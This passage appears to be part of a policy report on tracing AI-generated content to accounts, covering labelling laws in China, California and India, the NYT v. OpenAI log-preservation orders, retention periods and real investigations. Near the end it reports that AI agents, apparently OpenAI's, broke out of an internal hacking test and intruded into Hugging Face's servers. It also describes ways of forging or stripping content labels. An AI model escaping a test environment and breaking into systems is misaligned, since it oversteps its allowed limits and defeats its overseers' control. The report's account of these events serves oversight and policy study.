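A better order is to check the watermark first and the log second. Suppose a 400-token threatening letter arrives and the police have reason to think the sender used either Claude or ChatGPT. They submit it to both providers' detectors, each of which wrongly flags 1% of human-written letters, or about 2% together. If Anthropic's detector finds a mark, the police can send a legal request to Anthropic alone, giving the letter's date and asking it to search its log for the account, without involving other providers' customers.

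The second step works only if the provider still has the entry, and how long providers should keep such records has been disputed in court.

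## China, California and India: laws that require an identifier in AI content

The EU code helps an investigator find the right provider, but it doesn't give each output its own number. China, California and India all require some kind of identifier, at least in images, audio and video. The three identifiers point to different things, and none of the laws sets up a shared database for looking them up.

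### China: a company code and a content number

China's rules are in two documents that took effect on September 1, 2025. Four agencies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued the Labelling Measures, which the state broadcaster 央视新闻 reprinted with the regulator's answers to questions. A mandatory national standard sets the technical format. The Geopolitechs newsletter post *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* contains an English translation of the standard.

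The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and they require two labels. The first is visible or audible, and applies where the content might mislead the public. On a picture, the caption must be at least 5% as high as the shortest side is long. An audio clip can carry a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is "AI" in Morse code. The second label is hidden in the file's metadata, and providers must add it whether or not the content could mislead anyone. It has these fields:

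- **Label.** The value is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if a platform suspects it.
- **ContentProducer.** This is the name or code of the provider.
- **ProduceID.** This is a unique number that the provider gives to the content.
- **ContentPropagator and PropagateID.** These hold the name or code of the platform that distributed the content, and that platform's own number for it.
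- **Two reserved fields.** Providers and platforms can use them for security data, such as a digital signature.

An organisation's provider code has 27 characters, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, a help page for business customers. Eighteen of them are the number under which the organisation is registered with the state. The others show whether the provider is an organisation or an individual and which of its services or models made the content.

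Suppose a fake photograph of a flooded railway station spreads online. Anyone with the original file can read in its metadata which company's service made it. An investigator can then give that company the ProduceID and ask which account it belongs to. Only the company can answer, because the number has no meaning outside its systems. American drug verification depends on the manufacturer in the same way.

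The label is easier to fake than a drug code because its main fields are plain text and the signature is optional. A forger could type in another company's code and an invented number. The label also has room for only one platform, and a file may contain only one such label, so a video that passes through three platforms cannot carry a record of its whole route.

The hidden label is weakest for text, which loses its metadata when copied. The regulator chose not to require hidden marks in the wording because they were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Providers must put a visible label in files that users download, copy or export, but users can easily delete the words "AI-generated".

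### The six-month log

Article 9 of the Measures lets a provider supply pictures without a visible label to users who want them, if the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The hidden label stays in the file, and the provider must keep information about the recipient, and other relevant logs, for at least six months.

This is a legal minimum, like the one for drug records. It applies at a sensible point, because the provider has to know who received the output that is easiest to pass off as real.

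Article 9 doesn't expressly require the provider to log the prompt, the output or the ProduceID. If a company recorded only that 5,000 accounts had received unlabelled pictures in May, an investigator trying to trace one picture could only narrow it to those 5,000 accounts. The retention period may also be too short, since a fraud discovered after seven months falls outside it.

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a duty to keep logs of all content produced. But Article 9 covers only output without a visible label, so any wider duty must come from other Chinese rules.

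### California: provider, version, time and identifier

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later moved its start to August 2, 2026, the day the EU's marking duty began. On September 30, 2026, an amendment called SB 1000 rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect. The Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, while the first version covered only systems with more than a million monthly users.

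The duties apply to images, video and audio, but not to text. Under the amended law, which CalMatters (2026) publishes in its database of bills, the provider must embed a "latent disclosure", meaning a hidden one, as far as this is technically feasible. It has to convey:

- the provider's name;
- the name and version of the AI system;
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content;
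- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created or altered the content.

From 2029 the disclosure must also show whether the system is mainly an assistive technology for people with disabilities. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Cropping, resizing or colour correction does not count as altering the content.

The Act does not define "unique identifier". The most natural reading is one number per output, as in China, and even under another reading the exact time would narrow the search. A provider can also embed a link to a permanent web page that holds the information. It would then have to keep a page for each output online indefinitely, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring a database. But the page would not need to name the account, and the disclosure rules do not require the provider to keep any other record that does.

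Each provider must offer the public a free tool, either its own or a third party's, for reading the disclosure. Anyone can upload a file or enter a web address, and the tool reports the "system provenance data" it finds, defined as information that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. The tool must not reveal personal information in the file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed after being told that the information cannot be withdrawn from copies already in circulation.

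The provider may keep personal information about people who use the tool, or from the files they check, only as strictly necessary to comply with the Act. A woman who uploads a fake nude picture of herself should therefore not end up in the provider's records. She also can't count on the provider to keep the picture as evidence, so she needs to save her own copy.

When the Act took effect, the penalty was $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A provider that embedded no identifier for 30 days would owe at least $150,000. That is a small sum for a large company but could be serious for the small developers that SB 1000 brought under the law.

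The Act also covers companies that license a model and then disable the disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that, under SB 1000, a provider that knows of such a change has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does not report having done either, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. The procedure works only if the provider knows about the change and can identify the licensee, and the provider has no duty to look for changes. Someone who anonymously downloads an open-weight model and removes the marking code will probably escape the procedure.

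### India: an identifier for the computer resource

India amended its IT Rules, which govern online platforms and other intermediaries, to cover "synthetically generated information". The government published a draft in October 2025, and the final version took effect on February 20, 2026, according to Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. Such content needs a visual label if it is visual and an audio disclosure if it is audio. Routine editing, translation, transcription and similar good-faith work are exempt if they do not produce a false or misleading record.

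Where technically feasible, the content must also carry permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* reports that the identifier is meant to identify the "computer resource" used to generate or modify the content. In Indian law, this term can cover a computer, a network or a piece of software. The identifier might therefore point to a company's image generator without distinguishing between the images it produces. A provider could comply with an identifier much more like the product code on a drug pack than the serial number.

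India relies heavily on the platforms. According to LawStreet, a legal news site, they may not let anyone remove or suppress the label or metadata. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use automated tools to check the answer.

### How the identifiers compare with a drug serial number

| | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that must carry the identifier | Generated files, but not pasted text | Images, video and audio | Visual and audio content |
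| Where it leads | Provider and single output | Provider, system version, time and probably a single output | Computer resource |
| Who can read it | Anyone can read the provider code, but only the provider can match the number | Anyone, with a free tool | No public tool required |
| Records that must be kept | Recipient details for six months, if the visible label is left off | None under the disclosure rules | None under the identifier clause |
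| Who has to check | Platforms look for a label | Users may check; large platforms get duties in 2027 | Large social media platforms test users' declarations |
| Removal | Banned for everyone | Provider must make it very difficult | Platforms may not allow it |

A Chinese platform only has to look for a label in the metadata, whereas a European pharmacist's scan queries a database. If the platform finds a label, it marks the post as AI-generated and adds its own name or code and number. It does not have to check with the provider that the ProduceID was ever issued, so an invented number passes. A copied real number also passes, and because people often repost pictures, a second copy raises no suspicion.

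Of the three laws, China's comes closest to drug serialization on the duty to check, because platforms must inspect every upload, much as pharmacists must scan nearly every pack. It also has the broadest ban on tampering. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or to supply tools for doing so. The Measures leave penalties to other laws.

Even a strict ban has less effect on AI content than it would on medicines. A missing code on a drug pack is a warning sign, but most ordinary photographs have no AI label, so an AI picture that has lost its label doesn't stand out.

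### Ten months of enforcement in China

China's rules are the oldest of the three, and OCPL's study describes how companies and users behaved during the first ten months. Providers generally labelled their output, but some profited from the exception in Article 9. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina gave free users marked pictures and sold unmarked ones to subscribers. The company's Seedance 2.0 service for overseas users left the visible mark off by default, and people in China could reach it through a VPN.

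A screenshot, a change of format or an export from editing software can remove the hidden label. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered to remove visible labels, and free tools for doing so were available on the code-sharing site GitHub. This also weakens the six-month log, because a user who removes the visible label with such a tool doesn't have to ask the provider for an unlabeled copy, so the provider has no request to log under Article 9.

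Without metadata, platforms have to rely on the user's declaration, automatic detectors and human reviewers. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors recognised 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real images with AI edits. In early June 2026 the study's author still found many obviously AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote, two of the largest Chinese platforms. This was one person's browsing, not a random sample, so we can't estimate from it what share of AI-made videos lacked labels.

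The official numbers do not settle that either. One campaign removed 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, not all of it AI-made. Users upload over 130 million videos a day, or about 7.8 billion in two months, so the campaign removed the equivalent of about one in 8,000. Nobody knows how many of the rest should have had a label. Rednote reported more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI. It probably made this effort less because of the law than because its business depends on people believing that they are talking to other people.

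Platforms also labelled human work as AI. Writers who followed popular templates complained that platforms had flagged their posts, and some digital artists livestreamed themselves drawing to prove that their pictures were their own. OCPL argues that these errors increase demand for evasion tools, which make detection harder.

California's amended rules are only two months old, so there has been little time to study compliance with them.

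### Anonymity and free expression

A number that links a picture or video to an account can expose a blackmailer, but it can also expose someone who satirised an official. This risk is greatest in China. The police ministry, which helped write the Measures, also summons and penalises people who use AI to produce what it considers fake news. Article 12 requires providers to share labelling information more widely to help the authorities fight crime. The regulator has said openly that the labels should show, among other things, "who generated it".

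In its ten published answers, the regulator discusses costs, timing and the spread of false information, but not anonymity. Its main concession to users is the exception for unlabelled output, which it presents as a response to public concerns and industry needs. The exception is a poor one for anyone worried about surveillance, because it replaces the visible label with a log entry.

California's lawmakers dealt with the problem more directly by keeping users' identities out of what the verification tool reveals. A California legislative committee's analysis of SB 1000 recorded no timely objections. But leaving identities out of the tool's results protects users mainly from the public. The provider can still match the unique identifier with an account if it has kept its own logs, and the Act's retention limits apply to the verification tool, not to those logs. The police may therefore still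 be able to identify an anonymous artist.

SB 1000 also dropped the requirement that providers offer users a visible label. The legislature said that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. Creators never had to use the visible label, so the change doesn't reduce their obligations. Those who want to label their work openly can no longer count on the provider's tool to do it, and viewers will depend more on checking the hidden disclosure.

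India's draft rules would have required labels to cover at least 10% of a picture or fill the first 10% of an audio clip. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* reports that, after a public consultation, the government replaced this with a requirement to label content "clearly and prominently". This change removed the heaviest burden on creators. According to LatestLaws' *Rules to regulate AI-generated content notified*, platforms must still act on lawful takedown orders within three hours, leaving them almost no time to contest an order against a parody. For an anonymous creator in India, quick removal may be a more immediate threat than the identifier, which only has to trace content to the software that made it.

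## The New York Times v. OpenAI: keeping chat logs and protecting users

An identifier in a picture can be traced to an account only while the provider still has the matching record. China sets a six-month minimum for some of these records, but elsewhere the provider mostly decides when to delete them. For four and a half months in 2025, an American court required OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted.

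The case is about copyright, not misuse. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers, including the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting, joined later. The publishers allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT gives users copies without payment. To prove the second allegation, they wanted to see what ChatGPT had written for its users.

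### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles pre-trial disputes in the case, to make OpenAI keep every chat. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and whether a law prevented this or OpenAI was unwilling. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws in many countries.

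The publishers tried again in May with a letter about how many chats OpenAI was deleting. On May 13 Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities, or API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs OpenAI never stored.

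The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete their chats to "cover their tracks". If so, the remaining chats would understate the copying. In its objection of June 3, OpenAI (2025) answered that:

- the publishers had no evidence for this, and by their own estimate at least 99.994% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims;
- OpenAI already kept tens of billions of chats, enough for a representative sample;
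- API customers could not delete individual log entries, so the theory did not apply to them;
- full compliance would take months of engineering work and break promises to users.

Wang had already refused on May 16 to reconsider the order. She asked both sides for a way to test OpenAI's assumption that the deleted chats were much like the others. At a hearing on May 27 she said the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI reported that she also endorsed its plan for comparing samples. On June 26 Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

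That inference seems weak for newspaper articles, since people delete chats for many reasons and few would think to hide that they had read the news. The inference is much stronger for misuse that an investigator would want to trace. Someone who used a chatbot to write a threatening letter has an obvious reason to delete the chat the same day.

Users had little say in this. Someone outside the case asked to join it, objecting to the publishers' "overreaching into the private affairs of third parties", but the court denied the motion on procedural grounds. OpenAI argued on users' behalf, although it also had its own reasons for keeping the chats from the publishers. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" to protect conversations with chatbots.

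OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, by agreement between the two sides. Under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, most of them little-known news sites.

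### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI's ordinary archive was also hard to search. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses chats before moving them to offline storage, after which only a few details, such as the date, remain readable. To find every chat that mentions The New York Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of them. The 2023 log search experiment assumed a database that was ready to search, so a real search could take much longer. Knowing the date would again shorten the work, since OpenAI would have to decompress only the chats from that day.

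The two sides therefore agreed to work with a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion chats, then asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million, which they chose from a list OpenAI had supplied. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the sample as random and dates it from December 2022 to November 2024, so it contains no chats from the months when the preservation order was in force.

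A sample can show how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, but it is nearly useless for tracing one text. If the archive holds 20 billion chats, a sample of 20 million has a one in 1,000 chance of including a particular chat.

In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample. OpenAI offered instead to search it for passages from their works and hand over only the matches. The publishers' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. On November 7 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of them, after removing identifying details. In December she explained that the other chats mattered too, because OpenAI's fair use defence (the claim that copyright law permits its use of the articles) relied partly on how people use ChatGPT.

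OpenAI appealed to Stein, citing a case in which a higher court had blocked the release of thousands of wiretapped calls that had not been checked for relevance. It also complained of a double standard, because Wang had let the Times withhold its own staff's chats with a tool built on OpenAI's models. Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. *When Chats Become Evidence* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that he considered the wiretap case different because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He found no rule requiring a court to choose the least intrusive method. He also found that the small sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data were enough to protect users.

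In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected works, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reported that the publishers also complained that OpenAI had redacted far too much and had replaced millions of the selected chats with others, apparently because it had deleted the originals.

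On July 9 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it deleted or compressed billions of chats, which made them unsearchable, and misdescribed other logs that were already searchable and stripped of names. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers said an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims. These are one side's accusations, but if they are true, police and courts should not simply accept a provider's statement that it cannot search its logs.

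Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting in November for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial.

### Which logs last 10, 45 or 400 days

Suppose someone uses an AI model to write a blackmail letter, and the police get the letter 10, 45 or 400 days later. The table shows whether the provider would still have the text under its usual rules. OpenAI's retention periods are the ones it published in 2025. Google's and Anthropic's come from Ansari's survey, Anthropic's consumer policy and Axios' report on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

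| Where the letter was written | Retention period | Day 10 | Day 45 | Day 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro, chat not deleted | Until the user deletes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro, chat deleted on day 0 | Up to 30 days after deletion | Probably | No | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | Set by the customer's administrator | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| OpenAI API, default settings | Up to 30 days | Yes | No | No |
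| Google Vertex AI, abuse monitoring | 90 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude, consumer who allows training | Five years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, business customer | 30 days | Yes | No | No |
| API with zero data retention | None | No | No | No |

The careless blackmailer who leaves the chat in place can still be traced after 400 days, but one who deletes it becomes untraceable within about a month. American drug companies must keep their transaction records for six years whatever their customers want, so the records would still exist if a trace began on day 400.

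Exceptions to OpenAI's deletion rules can help an investigator. OpenAI may keep content from accounts it has banned, and it can keep deleted chats longer for security or legal reasons. But a ban helps only if OpenAI noticed the misuse at the time. A company that built its own app on OpenAI's API may have a copy of the output after OpenAI has deleted the log, and so may a zero data retention customer.

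The preservation order also created an exception. If a user in New York wrote the letter on June 1, 2025 and deleted it that evening, OpenAI would have moved it to a separate store. Under the October agreement, it should still have been there 400 days later, on July 6, 2026. If the user was in Paris, OpenAI no longer had to keep the letter.

### Why names are not the main problem

A drug transaction record lists a product, a lot, a date and two companies. In the United States, tracing ends at the pharmacy, so the record does not show who took the medicine. Publishing the whole file would not affect most patients.

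Chat logs record things people might not tell anyone else. OpenAI's examples include an intimate letter to a partner, questions about immigration status, household finances and a journalist's investigation. The logs also contain other people's secrets, as when a user asks how to deal with a violent husband or a sick colleague.

Before handing over the 20 million chats, OpenAI removed names, contact details and identifying numbers. But its witnesses told the court that the process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details or source code. The remaining details often identify the writer anyway. For example, if a user asks for help with a resignation letter and mentions that she is the only doctor on a named island, she can be identified without her name.

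In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters worked out who one of them was. A chat usually contains much more text than a search query, so it should be easier to link to a person. Removing names makes casual snooping harder, but it doesn't make a collection of chats anonymous. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the November order, is too sweeping when it calls "anonymized data" a "gibberish term".

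Removing names also makes a log harder to search. The victim's name and street are probably the best search terms for finding a blackmail letter, but the provider's copy would no longer contain them.

### What European law requires

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for chats. Under Article 5, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its stated purpose requires, so it must justify each retention period and delete the data when the reason no longer applies. The law still applies when a code replaces the user's name if someone can link the code to the person.

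Watching for abuse can probably justify keeping logs for 30 or 90 days. Keeping everyone's chats for years in case the police ask would be harder to justify. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone companies keep everyone's connection records for at least six months to help fight serious crime. Chats reveal more than connection records, so a law requiring providers to keep all chats would probably face the same objection. Anthropic's five-year retention period has a different basis, because it applies to consumers who have allowed the company to train models on their chats.

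Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal claims and duties under EU or national law. An order from a New York court does not create such a duty, though OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims. On its own page, OpenAI responded to the question of whether the order violated the GDPR by saying only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. The court never had to settle the conflict, because the October agreement released the European chats from the order.

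### Logs for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act does require logs, but for a different purpose. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, can automatically record events while they run. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply to most such systems from August 2, 2026. In July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes the resulting sixteen-month gap. Since August 2026, people have had a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, but the logs that could support an explanation are not yet compulsory. A rejected loan applicant can ask for an explanation,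 for example, but the bank may have no record of what its system did.

Even a complete event log might not be enough to tell which step determined an output. Mahale simulated a chain of four steps in which one step looked up the decisive information and two had no influence on the result. When each step's effect was measured by changing it and rerunning the later steps with fresh random choices, a step with no influence always scored exactly the same as the decisive one. Telling them apart required a record of the random choices in the original run, and even then the decisive step scored zero in about a tenth of runs.

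These rules will rarely help trace a blackmail letter. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk just because someone can misuse it, and an event log does not have to include the text a system produced.

### Keeping less and still finding the source

Providers could keep less data than they do now, or restrict access to what they keep. Each approach would limit an investigator in a different way.

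The EU code allows a log that stores only outputs. The police could use such a log to confirm which company's model wrote the blackmail letter, but not to identify an account.

**Hashes.** The provider logs hashes and seals the user IDs, as in the system Brimhall and colleagues built. A search could still lead to an account, but a reviewer would have no stored text to check the match against, which is a serious drawback if the next step is to unseal the user ID and identify a customer.

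A provider could keep only the chats of flagged accounts. The October agreement works roughly this way, requiring OpenAI to keep the chats of accounts linked to the listed domains and letting it treat everyone else's normally. For misuse, an automatic filter would decide whose chats to keep. If a provider generated 2 billion replies a day and its filter flagged one in 1,000, it would keep 2 million a day and delete the rest quickly. But a phishing email can look just like a genuine notice from a bank, so the filter may miss it. The investigator would then find no entry and could not tell whether the filter had missed the text or another company's model had written it.

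Under sealed storage, the provider keeps everything for a fixed time but opens it only under a court order. OpenAI did something similar with the chats it preserved in 2025, which only a small, audited legal and security team could access. This approach preserves the most evidence, and its main drawback for an investigator is delay. OpenAI began processing the sample of 20 million chats in August 2025 and had not finished on December 10, although a search for a single letter would not require removing names from millions of chats.

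Wang and Stein rejected OpenAI's offer to run the search itself and hand over only the matches, but that arrangement suits this kind of inquiry much better than it suited the lawsuit. The publishers needed to study how people use ChatGPT in general, while an investigator tracing a single letter needs only the matching log entry. If the provider finds nothing, however, the investigator has to trust that it searched properly, so a court might want an independent expert to repeat the search.

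A later court can order the provider to open sealed storage for some other purpose. In OpenAI's case, 20 million of its users' chats with a chatbot became evidence in a copyright case. A short retention period protects best against this, because the provider cannot hand over a log that no longer exists. With a 90-day limit, the police could still trace a letter they received on day 45, but not one they received on day 400.

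## Four investigations: from a harmful output to its source

The blackmail letter in the previous section is invented, but in 2025 and 2026 police, companies and security researchers traced real outputs and actions of AI models. Four of these investigations are public in enough detail to compare. Police served a warrant on OpenAI. OpenAI investigated accounts on its own service. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to find out who had broken into its servers. The antivirus company ESET found a malicious program by unknown authors. The details that matter in each case are where the output turned up, how the investigators learned which provider to ask, what they used to search the log, what connected the account to a person, and how sure they could be.

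### A warrant for whoever typed these prompts

Agents of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal police agency, spent about a year trying to find out who ran a dark-web site for child sexual abuse material. According to *USA* (Brewster, 2025), a Forbes report on the newly unsealed warrant, they had little success until the site's administrator talked to an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, with all or part of the replies.

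The suspect had named the provider himself, so the agents knew whom to ask without a watermark or detector. As Gizmodo noted, the prompts seem to have had nothing to do with the alleged crimes. They only had to be distinctive, because the agents were using them much as an inspector uses a serial number. A provider that kept chats only from accounts its misuse filter had flagged would probably have deleted these prompts.

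Pfefferkorn (2025) explains in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that the agents' affidavit quoted two unusual prompts and ChatGPT's replies. The warrant covered whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies, which Pfefferkorn thinks makes a false positive highly unlikely.

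A rough calculation supports her. Suppose one account in a million happened to hold a reply similar enough to pass for the first one. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so about 800 accounts would match. If the second reply had the same odds and was unrelated to the first, the expected number of innocent accounts with matches for both would be 0.0008. These odds are invented, and people who ask about one subject may be more likely than average to ask about the other. Still, a second text narrows the search far more than a stricter threshold on the first could.

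Pfefferkorn is concerned about the warrants that come next. Police have used "reverse keyword warrants" to ask Google for everyone who searched for a particular phrase. A request for everyone who looked up a street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. The same request for a ChatGPT prompt would expose every user who had typed something similar. Google received so many requests for location data that it stopped storing Android users' location history, and Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI could make a similar technical change.

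She also asks how well, and how far back, OpenAI can search for a text when the police do not know the account. OpenAI's policy at the time required requests to identify the account "unambiguously". The company evidently accepted distinctive text as enough in this case, but the policy did not cover text that matched several accounts.

The link from the account to the man is the least certain part. The warrant covered names, addresses, payment data and details of the user's other conversations. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. The headline of heise online's *Precedent*, a German news report, credits ChatGPT data with identifying the administrator. The police have arrested a suspect, but the arrest does not show whether the name came from the spreadsheet, the undercover chats or somewhere else. The case is good evidence that investigators can trace a few distinctive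 lines to an account, but only weak evidence that they can use the account to identify a person.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and about half as many in the first, according to Pfefferkorn. She calls the volume remarkably low for a service with so many users. These counts do not show how many requests began with a piece of text rather than a name or an email address.

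The main table in OpenAI's report for July to December 2025 also omits national security requests. OpenAI reports these separately because the US government requires companies to report them in ranges. They include national security letters, which can require limited information about a user's identity, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can also cover the content of chats.

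OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent in ordinary American cases, with an exception for emergencies involving death or serious injury. An Irish subsidiary, operating under Irish law, serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The investigator therefore needs some idea of where the user lives, which may be what they hoped to learn from the log.

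Pfefferkorn expects the numbers to rise as other agencies learn what OpenAI can provide. In Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), Diggs, a former US attorney, also predicted "a lot more warrants" of this kind. The 2024 figures predate the publicity about the warrant, so neither prediction can be checked against them. In a later lecture, Pfefferkorn (2026) said that the more a model remembers about its user, the more useful its log becomes to the police.

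### OpenAI works outward from its own logs

Police usually start with a text and look for an account, but a provider can start with an account and look for where its text went. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, includes several inquiries of the second kind.

One investigation concerned Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram and X. A ChatGPT user had generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators searched for them online and found six, each posted by a different X account. Other comments by the same user appeared word for word on X and Telegram, under accounts that declared no connection to Rybar.

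This is a log search in reverse, and it was easier because the investigators had a handful of known texts to look for, and whoever posted them had not reworded them. Six matches from one batch can hardly be a coincidence. But OpenAI could not confirm how the text got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts that posted it. The user may have run those accounts or supplied text to people who did.

OpenAI connected the user to Rybar partly because Rybar's own channels and website had posted some of the network's output. The user had also asked ChatGPT for help with commercial proposals on Rybar's behalf. This evidence points to an organisation rather than a named individual.

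Another investigation in the report shows that searching for the published text can reveal little. OpenAI banned an account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The status report mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on X and two other sites, with posts that matched the status report's description.

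OpenAI's models did not appear to have generated those posts. If the Japanese police had sent one to OpenAI and asked for a log search, the search would probably have found no match, even though the company held the operator's paperwork describing the whole operation.

OpenAI checked those records against other public traces. The user had described a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal information about dissidents. The same words were the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied to a Chinese influence network in May 2024. A rare string like this is much better evidence of a connection than a shared opinion or picture. In a separate inquiry, OpenAI found that accounts from two operations had posted the same images, and judged that this was not enough to establish a connection.

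For the users' location, the company relied on habits. In one group of accounts, the users:

- wrote their prompts in Chinese;
- were mostly active during business hours in mainland China;
- connected through VPNs, which hide the user's real network address;
- drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong company, but prompted in the simplified characters used on the mainland.

People can fake each of these, though faking them all for months would take discipline. Some people reveal what they are doing. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, a user who wanted tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

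An output-only log, which the EU code permits, would have kept the polished status report but not the language of the prompts or the refused request. The refused request shows that the user was planning the campaign, not just describing it.

### How far to trust a provider's own findings

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published on August 25, 2026, describes a newer case. OpenAI had banned accounts that very likely originated in Russia and were generating posts to promote the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. The users had told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian, and that instruction was in the log even if the posts contained no such clues.

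Starting from these posts, OpenAI concluded that the institute's website was the core of the operation. ChatGPT had not written the website's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them, and 34 were copied from other publications. The website was still online when Fortune (2026) reported on the bans.

OpenAI's logs are good evidence that people writing in Russian used ChatGPT to promote the institute, but weaker evidence about who runs it. OpenAI found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but said it could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

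Anyone can confirm that a post exists and that an article is a copy, but only OpenAI can check the first step, whether its model generated the post. In the drug systems, a pharmacist's alert goes to a manufacturer, and a regulator can demand that manufacturer's records. OpenAI's threat reports have no comparable reviewer, which matters when the company publicly names an organisation as the core of a covert operation.

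### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's staff had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and used them to reconstruct a timeline and identify the credentials it had touched, but they did not know which model the agents used. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it could have been a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one.

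The analysts had first tried to study the records with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, so this use left no log with a provider.

The source turned out to be OpenAI, whose agents had broken out of an internal test of hacking ability. Neither company knew this at first:

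| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
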